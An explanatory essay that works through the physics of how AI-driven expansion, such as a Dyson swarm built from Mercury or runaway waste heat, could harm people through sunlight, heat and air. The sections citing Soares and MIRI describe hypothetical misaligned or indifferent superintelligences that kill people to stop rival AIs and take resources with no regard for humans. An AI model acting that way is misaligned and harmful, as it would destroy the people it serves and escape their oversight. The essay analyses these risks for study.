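# Sunlight, Heat and Air: How AI Expansion Could Harm People Through Resources Nobody Owns

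## How can people be harmed through something nobody owns?

An expanding AI economy could kill or impoverish people by using up or spoiling things that everyone depends on but nobody owns. It would not have to attack anyone or take their property. Sunlight is the simplest case. Suppose automated factories on Mercury turn the planet into solar collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun. Each collector blocks the light that strikes it, and with enough of them, Earth darkens and begins to freeze. The machines have stayed tens of millions of kilometres away from everyone, and people still own their farms and houses, but the farms no longer grow anything.

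Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), two researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examined in *Eternity in six hours* whether a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. Their plan was to dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors. A first square kilometre of solar panels on the surface would power some mining, the mined material would become more collectors, and those would power more mining. Even if each batch took five years to process and place in orbit, the planet would be gone in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors would then have the area of a complete sphere around the Sun. This is a calculation of what known physics permits, with some generous assumptions about automation, not a forecast. The plan does not require anyone to wish Earth harm, but the collectors would intercept sunlight on its way to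 Earth.

### Title, commons and side effects

An *unowned commons* is a resource that many people depend on and nobody holds title to. *Title* is a legally recognised right to hold a thing, exclude others from it and receive compensation for its loss. A farmer can have title to a field, but nobody has title to the sunlight on its way there. Some legal systems give light and air some protection, but it falls well short of ownership of the sunlight in space.

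An *externality* is a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it, and that whoever causes it does not pay. The textbook example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. *Incidental harm* is a side effect of pursuing something else, and whoever causes it neither wants nor needs it. Many harms are both, but only an externality depends on who pays. A factory that fully compensates its neighbours still harms them incidentally, though the cost is no longer an externality. If solar collectors darkened Earth and their owners compensated nobody, the harm would be both incidental and an externality.

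Harm is incidental, rather than an attack, if the plan that causes it would go ahead unchanged on an Earth with no people. An attack would be pointless there, because hurting people is either its aim or its means. Seizure of property differs from both because the victim loses a particular thing they owned.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives reasons why an AI wholly indifferent to humanity would still destroy it, and they involve different kinds of harm. The AI might burn the living world for fuel, which would be an enormous seizure of property, since much of that world is somebody's crops or timber. It might kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence that could become its rival. This would be an attack even without malice, because the AI would be killing people to make itself safer. Or it might enclose the Sun for energy and let the biosphere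 freeze. Soares writes that "consuming the sun works just fine," and the AI could do this without needing anyone's body or belongings.

An AI could follow rules against attacking people and taking their property to the letter and still carry out the Mercury plan, because neither rule covers sunlight.

Incidental harm can also come about in two ways. A collector that shades Earth gains energy from the light it blocks, so letting that light through would mean giving up a little energy. A smokestack's operator gains nothing from having smoke in the air, but saves by not cleaning it up or not slowing down. In both cases the reason for doing harm has nothing to do with the people harmed, but the sacrifice needed to avoid the harm differs.

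### Where AI comes in

A *misaligned AI* is one whose aims differ from what its makers and the public want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned against building AI more capable than people, explains in *The Problem* why this could happen. Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece. Training works on behaviour that developers can observe, so the system may end up with aims that are only stand-ins for the intended ones. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who ate well and left them with a taste for sugar. That taste was a decent guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

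A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than humans at virtually every task. *Industrial expansion* is the rapid growth of factories, power and computing that AIs and robots build on Earth and in space. A *Dyson swarm* is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output, as in the Mercury plan. The *gap* is the part of the swarm that its builders might leave empty so that sunlight still reaches Earth.

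The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, describes how this harm could arise as a side effect. Many tasks go better with more physical resources, and a superintelligent system could be very good at acquiring them. People might end up with almost none because the system neglected their needs while carrying out its task.

This kind of harm doesn't require misalignment. People have changed the air with ordinary machines and without meaning to hurt anyone, and an AI that faithfully serves a careless owner could do the same on a larger scale. Misalignment combined with superintelligence makes the problem harder because the usual remedies (complaint, regulation and switching the AI off) all depend on someone being able to enforce them.

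### Sunlight, heat and air

Three commons matter most here, and people need different things from each.

Sunlight supplies food, fresh water and warmth. According to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, absorbed sunlight drives photosynthesis, evaporates water, melts snow and warms the land, sea and air. Nearly all human food depends on that photosynthesis, and rain depends on that evaporation. People need a continuing supply of sunlight because they can't stockpile it, and very little of what it provides is stored. Without it, they could live on grain reserves for a while, and the oceans would release their warmth slowly.

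The second commons is Earth's capacity to shed heat. All the energy that people or machines use ends up as *waste heat*, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it to space. NASA's *Earth's Energy Budget* compares a planet that absorbed energy without radiating any to a sink with the tap running and no drain. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface at twice the temperature (measured from absolute zero) gives off sixteen times as much. This keeps the planet stable, but it also means that Earth can shed additional heat only by becoming warmer. There is therefore a limit to how much heat it can shed at temperatures that suit crops and human bodies, and every use of energy that adds heat to the planet takes up part of that capacity.

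A swarm could damage this second commons without blocking Earth's sunlight. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that life on Earth could persist inside a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit, where it would not come between Earth and the Sun. Even there, it would raise Earth's temperature.

The third resource is the composition of the air. People need oxygen at a pressure their lungs can use, an ozone layer that screens out most of the harmful ultraviolet light, and a mixture of greenhouse gases that keeps the surface from freezing or overheating. Unlike sunlight, the air is a limited stock, and some of what industry puts into it stays there for a long time. The planet also loses most of its heat through the air. By NASA's accounting, the atmosphere radiates to space heat equal to 59 percent of the incoming sunlight, while the surface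 radiates only 12 percent directly. A change in the air's gases therefore changes how easily heat escapes.

The swarm, though the most dramatic of the threats, may not be the most pressing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the by-products of rapid industrialisation ruining Earth's climate were "much more important than the dyson sphere" and easier to believe in. He gave no calculation, but the ordering seems reasonable, since industry on Earth would probably have to grow a good deal before anyone could take Mercury apart, and people would face its heat and fumes first.

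### The energy budget

A few numbers give the scale of the problem. They are in watts. One watt is one joule of energy per second. The very large numbers are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) sets reference values for sums of this kind. The IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives the Sun's output as 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts and Earth's radius at the equator as 6.378 × 10⁶ metres. Earth orbits at about 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. By the time sunlight has travelled that far it has spread over a sphere with that radius, and Earth catches only what falls on its own disc. With R for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, Earth's share is

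πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplying by the Sun's output gives roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of intercepted sunlight. A second route leads to the same place: full sunlight at Earth's distance carries 1,361 watts per square metre, and 1,361 times the area of the disc is again 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect 29 percent of this back to space, according to NASA. Earth absorbs the remaining 71 percent, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and must radiate it away again. Climate scientists often average these flows over the whole globe, which gives 340 watts per square metre arriving and about 240 absorbed. The 340 is a quarter of 1,361 because a sphere has four times the area of a disc of the same radius.

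Earth intercepts as much energy from the Sun in just under an hour as the world's economy uses in a year. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. This excludes fuels that aren't commercially traded, such as firewood that families gather for themselves, which is another reason to round the average up to 2 × 10¹³ watts.

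The smallest figure is for human bodies. A person runs on about 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people need 8 × 10¹¹ watts. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same figure.

| Flow of energy | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
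| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Human energy use in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Food energy of eight billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Earth's sunlight (second row) carries about 200,000 times the energy in everyone's food (last row). *Sparing Earth* means leaving the planet habitable for people, with its daylight, weather and oceans. An AI could instead keep some people alive in shelters under lamps, or as digital copies. Growing food under lamps takes far more energy than the food contains, so the last row understates what shelters would need, but they could still need much less energy than a sunlit planet. An AI with a faint wish to keep humans in existence might therefore not spare Earth.

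The 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ figure also covers only light. An industry that had to protect Earth's air and limit the heat it releases there might grow more slowly, and the table doesn't include the loss from that delay.

Still, the share is minute, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. Some expect that an AI with the rest of the Sun's energy available would leave Earth alone. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* supports a version of this view, on the ground that a mature superintelligence with a large enough lead over humanity could ensure humanity's survival using few of its resources. Others, including Yudkowsky in the MIRI essay, reply that leaving Earth alone would still mean giving up some sunlight, which an AI with no interest in people has no reason to do.

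## What would solar collectors in space do to the light reaching Earth?

The effect depends mostly on where the collectors are. A million large satellites around Earth would block almost no sunlight. A complete swarm of collectors around the Sun would end daylight on Earth if it were inside Earth's orbit. If it were outside, it wouldn't block daylight but would overheat the planet. Builders could leave a gap for Earth, but the gap would have to be about 30,000 times larger than the usual figure, and it wouldn't be enough on its own.

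### Satellites around Earth

Several companies want to put data centres in orbit, where panels can collect sunlight nearly all the time. In *Rings in the Sky*, Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) modelled how three of these proposals would change the night sky. The largest, from SpaceX, has about a million satellites of roughly 800 square metres each, counting panels and radiators, and the company has since said they could be 1,500 square metres. Quartz (2026) reports that the panels on SpaceX's first design produce 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square metre, which implies 600 square metres of panel alone. Given these figures, 1,000 square metres per satellite is a reasonable round estimate.

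A million satellites of that size have a total area of 1,000 square kilometres. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of about 128 million square kilometres. Even if all the satellites were between Earth and the Sun at once, facing the Sun and not overlapping, they would block only about 8 millionths of Earth's sunlight.

The real figure would be lower. About half of SpaceX's satellites would follow the terminator, the line between day and night. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, explains that the plane of such an orbit is perpendicular to the direction of the Sun. Seen from the Sun, these satellites would form a ring around Earth's edge, and their shadows would mostly miss the planet. Operators choose these orbits because a satellite that never passes behind Earth stays in sunlight. Such a satellite also stays out of the space between Earth and the Sun,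 apart from brief crossings in some seasons because of Earth's tilt. The other half would circle nearer the equator and spend roughly a third of their time on the sunward side. At 800 square metres each, they would block little more than one millionth of the sunlight reaching Earth.

Nobody would notice the loss of 8 millionths of Earth's sunlight. *A LEO-Based Solar-Shade System to Mitigate Global Warming* (2015) uses a simple climate model in which blocking 1 percent of sunlight cools Earth by about 1.1 °C. In proportion, blocking 8 millionths would cool it by less than a thousandth of a degree. The Sun's output varies by about a tenth of a percent over its eleven-year cycle, which is more than a hundred times the share blocked.

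Dimming Earth by 1 percent would take about 1.3 million square kilometres of shade, or 1.3 billion of these satellites, constantly between Earth and the Sun. Satellites in low orbits can't stay there, and at any moment most of a ring is behind Earth, beside it or tilted to the light. The 2015 study therefore assumed a much larger ring, with an area of about 20 million square kilometres, or more than 4 percent of Earth's surface.

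Marcy calculates that a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts needs about 15 square kilometres of panels. At that rate, the same 1.3 million square kilometres of panels would generate about 430 terawatts, more than twenty times the power people use today. Orbital computing could therefore dim Earth noticeably, but only after growing far beyond anything companies have proposed.

Someone could also shade Earth on purpose. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Block Out the Sun* quotes a November 2025 post in which Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites could prevent global warming by making "tiny adjustments" to the sunlight reaching Earth. The physics is sound, but even a small percentage reduction requires a large area of shade. *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (2021) puts the upper end of what climate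 control would need at a 1.7 percent reduction, which means more than 2 million square kilometres of shade. Gizmodo adds that Musk had announced no plans to build such satellites and that the Starlink satellites already in orbit couldn't do the job.

In September, Business Today (2026) reported a later version of the idea, with satellites at the Earth-Sun Lagrange points. One of these points lies about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, and a shade near it can keep pace with Earth and stay between Earth and the Sun without drifting out of position. The main constraint is then the mass of the shade, according to *Deflective Sunshades* (2026).

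### A swarm closer to the Sun

The Mercury plan is far larger. Armstrong and Sandberg place their collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, 58 million kilometres, where a complete sphere would have over 300 million times the area of Earth's disc. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that sphere would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The collectors would mostly be lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the light becomes useful power.

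These assumptions also determine how quickly Earth would lose sunlight. At Mercury's distance, a square metre of collector receives about 9,100 watts and delivers about 3,000. A tenth of that, 300 watts, is used to launch material off the planet. Launching a kilogram takes about nine megajoules, so one square metre of collector can lift roughly 1,060 kilograms a year. Half of this is usable, enough for about 135 square metres of new collector. New collectors take five years to come into service, which slows the growth a great deal, but the swarm still eventually multiplies by about 2.7 every year.

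With growth like that, people would notice no change in daylight for three decades, and nearly all the dimming would come at the end. If the finished swarm blocked all of Earth's sunlight, it would have blocked about 37 percent a year earlier, 14 percent two years earlier, 5 percent three years earlier and 2 percent four years earlier.

Because of the five-year delay, mining would finish in year 31 but the last collectors would reach their orbits only around year 36. Mercury would be gone before Earth had lost even 1 percent of its sunlight. If people waited for measurable dimming before objecting, the material for those collectors would already have left Mercury.

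How much sunlight the swarm would block, the subject of an internet forum question titled *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, depends on how much the collectors overlap. Collectors scattered at random sometimes shade each other, so a total area equal to the whole sphere would let about 37 percent of the light through. Three times that area would let through 5 percent. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, expects a complete swarm to have enough material to cover the star several times over. Mercury could probably supply that material, because the reflecting film in Armstrong and Sandberg's design needs to be only about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with struts to support it. A builder who wanted the remaining light could therefore capture most of it.

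### Would Earth freeze?

Soares expects solar collectors in space to freeze the biosphere, whereas MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* describes sunlight "transformed to infrared," which would still warm the planet. Either could happen, depending on what the collectors do with the energy they capture.

Like a planet, a swarm has to radiate away its waste heat. Wright points out that computation and most other activities turn all the captured light into waste heat. The exception is energy that leaves in another form, such as a radio beam. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) applies the same principle to a complete sphere, which emits exactly as much power as its star. Larger spheres are cooler, and at Mercury's distance the outside would be about 630 K, or 360 °C.

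At about 630 K, the swarm would be too cool to glow visibly. A dark disc about 45 degrees across would replace the Sun in Earth's sky, and people would feel its heat. If the swarm radiated equally in all directions, every square metre facing it at Earth's distance would still receive about 1,361 watts. But plants use light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, and less than a ten-billionth of the swarm's energy would come out at wavelengths that short, so outdoor farming would end even if the fields stayed warm.

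Now suppose that a third of the captured energy leaves the solar system, perhaps as laser beams or in the motion of departing spacecraft. Earth would receive two-thirds of its former power, about 907 watts per square metre. Because a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, Earth's absolute temperature would fall by about 10 percent.

Surface temperature is harder to calculate. Earth reflects 29 percent of sunlight, but clouds and ice absorb infrared well, so Earth might absorb nearly everything the swarm sent. The greenhouse effect would also weaken, because it depends on air letting sunlight in more easily than it lets infrared out, and the swarm's energy would arrive as infrared. The table gives the global average surface temperature under three simple assumptions.

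| Power arriving at Earth | All absorbed, no greenhouse effect | 71% absorbed, no greenhouse effect | 71% absorbed, today's greenhouse effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, as infrared | 5 °C | −18 °C | 15 °C |
| Two-thirds of it, as infrared | −22 °C | −42 °C | −13 °C |

The left-hand column is probably the most accurate, though only a proper climate model could settle it. If all the energy comes back out as heat, Earth may be cold but not frozen solid. If a third of the energy goes elsewhere permanently, Earth freezes under every assumption in the table.

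The case without the loss seems the more natural assumption for a swarm that mainly runs computers. Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency of one-third doesn't by itself take any heat away from Earth, because energy used by machines inside the swarm still ends up as heat there. Their swarm is meant to launch probes to other galaxies, which would send energy away, but they calculate that the launches would need its full output for at most six hours, so Earth would hardly have time to cool.

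However, a swarm might not radiate equally in all directions. If its radiators faced away from Earth, the planet could become much colder than the table suggests. With no light or heat from outside, Earth's internal heat would keep the surface at only about 35 K, cold enough to freeze the air. The freeze Soares describes is therefore possible but not guaranteed, and crops would be lost even without it.

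### A swarm beyond Earth's orbit

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Freeman Dyson originally proposed a shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. A shell that far out would not block Earth's daylight, but it would trap heat.

Earth stays at a comfortable temperature partly because nearly all of its sky is extremely cold. A complete sphere of solar collectors would replace that sky with a warm surface. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's finding that a large, complete sphere of solar cells would warm Earth by 140 K, raising its average temperature above the boiling point of water at sea-level pressure.

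The warming depends on the sphere's size. A wall just outside Earth's orbit would be at about 390 K, and one at 2.13 astronomical units (one AU is Earth's distance from the Sun) would be at about 270 K. A rough energy balance gives about 60 K of warming inside a complete sphere at 2.13 AU, which would still be lethal. The 140 K figure therefore seems to apply to a sphere not much larger than Earth's orbit.

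Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 AU from the Sun. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of the surface of a full sphere at that distance. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. The electricity would amount to 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, some 800 billion times what people use now.

That last figure depends on the panels' design. If they gave off heat equally from both faces, a rough heat balance suggests Earth would warm by 8 or 9 K. Peters gives the panels a black outer layer to control their temperature, which presumably sends most of the heat outwards. A builder who left it off to save material would make Earth considerably hotter. Even 3 K is about as much warming as people are already struggling to avoid, and Peters expects Earth would need some form of temperature control.

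The larger difficulty is that collectors in the outer position need far more material to supply the same power. Sunlight at 2.13 AU is about 30 times weaker than at Mercury's distance, so collecting the same amount takes about 30 times the area. Peters's partial sphere would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon and deliver 4 percent of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would deliver a third of the Sun's output with about a quarter more material.

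Wright reaches a similar conclusion on more general grounds, finding that the best use of a given mass is usually a very small, hot sphere. Solar cells are a partial exception because they work badly when hot, and Peters found that small spheres inside Earth's orbit were either too hot or too damaging to Earth's sunlight. But mirrors and heat engines can tolerate more heat, and a builder who doesn't care about Earth has no reason to preserve its sunlight. Considering material alone, the more likely choice seems to be a position inside Earth's orbit, where the collectors would block sunlight from reaching Earth.

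### How large would the gap have to be?

MIRI's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is correct for the share of sunlight that lands on Earth. It doesn't give the size of the hole, because the Sun isn't a point. The following estimate is a new calculation from the sizes and distances of the Sun and Earth, not a published result.

At Mercury's distance, a hole covering 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere would have a radius of about 2,500 kilometres. The Sun is 1.4 million kilometres wide, so someone on Earth looking through the hole would see about a thirty-thousandth of its face. Daylight at its brightest would be about 13 times as bright as the light of a full moon, and crops would die just as they would with no hole.

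For the whole Sun to shine on the whole of Earth, the gap must contain every straight line from any point on the Sun to any point on Earth. Together these lines form a tapering beam, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. Let S be the Sun's radius (695,700 kilometres), R Earth's radius (6,378 kilometres), a the distance from the Sun to the swarm and d the distance from the Sun to Earth. For a swarm at Mercury's distance, a ÷ d is 0.387, and the beam's radius there is

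r = S − (S − R) × a ÷ d = 695,700 − 689,322 × 0.387 ≈ 429,000 kilometres.

The gap is then a share of the whole sphere equal to

πr² ÷ 4πa² = r² ÷ 4a² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one part in 73,000. This is still small, but it's 30,000 times the usual figure.

The gap also has to move. Earth takes a year to go around the Sun, while a collector at Mercury's distance takes 88 days, so collectors would keep drifting between Earth and the Sun. One solution would be to leave a permanent empty band all the way around the sphere, wide enough to keep the Sun visible from everywhere on Earth's orbit. The band would take up r ÷ a of the sphere, or about 0.7 percent. An estimate circulated on internet forums, 4 × 10⁻⁵, is about 170 times too small because it again treats the Sun as a point.

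| What the builders leave empty | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun's real width |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that follows Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A permanent band along Earth's path | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

Ordinary orbits can't avoid a permanent band, which is a worse problem than the band's size. Every free orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so a collector must either cross the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each trip or stay in that plane and never leave the band. The band could stay empty only if the collectors were light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold them in place, which means at most about 1.5 grams per square metre, even for a perfect mirror. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors average 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

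Heavier collectors could instead turn edge-on whenever they crossed the line between Earth and the Sun. A collector would be in the way for 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the time on average, or about seven minutes a year. In practice, it might turn aside for a few hours once every few decades, or more often if it orbited close to the plane of Earth's orbit. The swarm would lose only one part in 73,000 of its light.

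Extra collectors could recover most of even that loss. Only about one part in 30,000 of the light that passes through the gap hits Earth. The rest goes past, spread at Earth's distance over a patch centred on Earth and about 2.2 million kilometres in radius. Collectors around Earth, or further out, could catch it. They would need about 27 times the area of the gap because the light there is more spread out, but this is less than a two-thousandth of the swarm's total area. With enough of them, the loss would approach the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ share of the Sun's light that hits Earth, which is the smallest loss possible if Earth keeps its daylight. How much such a loss would matter to an AI depends on its total resources.

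### Keeping Earth cool and the gap open

Leaving a gap in an inner swarm would restore daylight without removing the infrared. Earth would receive 1,361 watts per square metre of sunlight through the gap and, if the swarm radiated equally in all directions, about the same again as heat from the collectors around it. The total energy reaching Earth would at least double. With today's greenhouse effect, a simple energy-balance calculation gives an average surface temperature above 80 °C, so an AI could kill everyone on Earth even if it left the Sun fully visible and did nothing else.

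The builders would have to send the heat elsewhere. Flat radiators parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit would help, because they would be nearly edge-on to Earth and give off most of their heat to the north and south. Earth would face only about 30 percent of the swarm at any moment, so the rest could radiate without restriction. A civilisation that can dismantle a planet could probably manage this, but it has to be part of the design, and it would restrict the swarm far more than the hole would.

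The gap would also need maintenance, because a collector that has lost control of its orientation can't turn edge-on to let sunlight through. If 1 percent of the collectors in a complete swarm failed in this way and stayed evenly spread, they would block about 1 percent of Earth's sunlight, as much as the shade ring in the 2015 study. The swarm's owners would lose only 1 percent of their power and might not think the repairs worthwhile.

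Collisions would make matters worse over long periods. Project Dyson (2026), which publishes plans for building a swarm, discusses the astrophysicist Brian Lacki's work on unmaintained swarms. Collectors hit each other, the fragments hit more collectors, and most swarms are destroyed within a few million years. Arranging the collectors in separate belts delays the collisions within each belt to tens of thousands of years. Any swarm that lasts must therefore have someone or something steering its collectors. That steering would protect the swarm by preventing collisions, but it would not necessarily keep the collectors out of Earth's light, since doing so would benefit only Earth.

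## How much waste heat could Earth take before people could not live on it?

The limit is probably a few hundred times the waste heat that people's energy use gives off today. That much heat would eventually warm Earth by about 10 °C, and hot, humid weather would at times kill people outdoors across much of the land where they now live. If energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would reach that level in about 250 years. An automated economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach it in eight or nine years. Both estimates assume energy sources that add heat to the planet, and some add much less than others.

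### Why used energy becomes heat

Almost all the energy machines use becomes heat, usually within hours. A car's engine turns fuel into motion, which the brakes and the air turn into heat. A computer chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat immediately. Batteries and smelted metal store some energy for longer, and a little escapes to space as light or radio waves. Efficient machines do more with each joule, but they still turn it into heat.

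Earth can only radiate this heat away, because the space around it is almost empty and can't carry heat off as air or water would. It already radiates the 240 watts per square metre that it absorbs from the Sun. If machines release a further q watts per square metre, Earth warms until it radiates 240 + q. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the new temperature is

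T = 255 K × (1 + q ÷ 240)^(1/4).

Here 255 K (−18 °C) is the temperature at which Earth radiates to space. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer because of the greenhouse effect, and the simplest assumption is that it warms by as many degrees as T does.

People use about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre. According to the formula, this warms Earth by a hundredth of a degree. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) compare q with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases trap, which is nearly 70 times as much.

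To warm Earth by 1 °C, q has to reach 3.8 watts per square metre, which is 95 times today's figure. For 10 °C of warming, T has to rise from 255 K to 265 K. The fourth power of 265 ÷ 255 is 1.166, so q has to reach 0.166 × 240, or 40 watts per square metre, which is 1,000 times today's figure.

These multiples are too high because the formula leaves out how the climate reacts to warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Carbon dioxide provides a rough estimate of the warming with these reactions included. Doubling it traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and would eventually warm Earth by 3 °C, according to climate scientists' central estimate. That is 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree. At that rate, about 33 times today's energy use would warm Earth by 1 °C, and about 325 times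 would warm it by 10 °C. The second figure is less certain because nobody has observed how the climate reacts to so much warming.

Balbi and Lingam also leave these reactions out and say their warming figures are probably too low. They checked their version of the formula against a detailed climate simulation of the heat that industry might release over the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

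### How much warming people can survive

People lose heat by sweating, but sweat evaporates slowly in humid air. The usual measure of heat and humidity together is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In theory, sweating no longer cools the body at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. In laboratory tests, young, healthy adults began to overheat in humid air at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C.

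Such conditions are rare today. Balbi and Lingam cite Sherwood and Huber's finding that 12 °C of global warming could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. They also cite a study that found heat stress across many species would begin at 10 °C of warming. A rise of about 10 °C is therefore a reasonable threshold for losing much of the inhabited world. People could still live in the far north, in high mountains and in cooled buildings, if they could find enough food.

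Food supplies might fail earlier. Balbi and Lingam's lowest threshold is 6 °C of warming, because one set of ecological models suggests that rapid warming of that size could make biodiversity collapse as species lost others they depend on. Their highest is 42 °C, at which large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere and the planet would start losing its oceans to space. In their formula, these thresholds are reached at roughly 500 and 4,300 times today's energy use.

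### Not all energy adds the same heat

All the heat released by using coal, oil, uranium and fusion fuel is new, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Power beamed down from solar satellites also adds new heat, since most of the sunlight they collect would have missed Earth.

Solar panels add heat to Earth because they are darker than most land and absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, are therefore too generous to solar when they call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe on the grounds that the sunlight was already on its way to the ground. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt of power, and they treat this as a lower bound.

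Real panels can add much more heat. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on pale desert that reflects 35 of them. A panel there might reflect 10 and turn 20 into electricity. The desert then absorbs 25 more watts, so each watt of electricity adds 1.25 watts of heat, about as much as power beamed from space. A nuclear plant adds about three watts, because only a third of its heat becomes electricity. On farmland that reflects 20 percent of sunlight, the same panel would add only half a watt, and on the dark ocean it would add nothing.

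Land area also limits solar power on the ground. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of essays on how fast an automated economy could grow, panels on all the world's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 330 times today's energy use. If they absorbed an extra tenth of the sunlight reaching the land, they would add about 5 watts per square metre and eventually warm Earth by around 4 °C. Covering all the land would also leave people nowhere to grow food. But most land has an owner, so this would mean seizing property on a vast scale, whereas the owner of a fusion plant can heat the whole planet from a single plot.

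### How soon could it happen?

The time to reach any threshold depends much more on the growth rate than on the threshold. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it takes ln M ÷ ln(1 + g) years to grow by a factor of M, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares yearly doubling with growth of 2.3 percent a year, which multiplies energy use by about ten every century. It assumes that all the additional energy adds heat.

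| Eventual result | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C warmer, with climate feedbacks | 33 | 150 | 5 |
| 1 °C warmer, without feedbacks | 95 | 200 | 7 |
| 10 °C warmer, with feedbacks | 325 | 250 | 8 |
| 10 °C warmer, without feedbacks | 1,000 | 300 | 10 |

Uncertainty about feedbacks shifts the date when warming reaches 10 °C by about 50 years at the slower growth rate, but by less than two years at the faster one. If machines gave off a tenth of the heat for the same work, slow growth would cancel the saving in a century, and yearly doubling would cancel it in a little over three years.

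Balbi and Lingam mostly consider slow growth. They find that a planet whose energy use grows by 1 percent a year could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years after exponential growth begins, which they place around 1800 for Earth. If growth is instead counted from today's energy use, their formula gives about 630 years to reach their 6 °C threshold and 840 years to reach 42 °C.

An economy that doubled every year would be far outside historical experience, but one that no longer needed human workers might grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that its growth would then depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. American factories take about two years to produce goods worth as much as their own buildings and equipment. Better management by AI might cut that to about a year, so a year is a plausible first doubling time for robots and the factories that build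 them. Later generations could double faster. Rats double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions, and some insects in days, so physics allows complicated things to reproduce that quickly.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches similar figures from American government data on what each industry buys from every other. With present methods and no human labour, the economy could double about every seven months at the fastest. If it ran on today's kind of solar panels, it would double about every 17 months, because a panel takes so long to generate as much energy as went into making it. Thin panels built to last only one year could greatly shorten this time. A power grid made from them could double in between ten days and a month, but the rest of the economy might not keep up, since robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains.

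The times in the yearly-doubling column are somewhat too short because the column starts from an automated economy that already uses as much energy as humanity does now. If the machines begin at 1 percent of that, they need almost seven more doublings to reach it.

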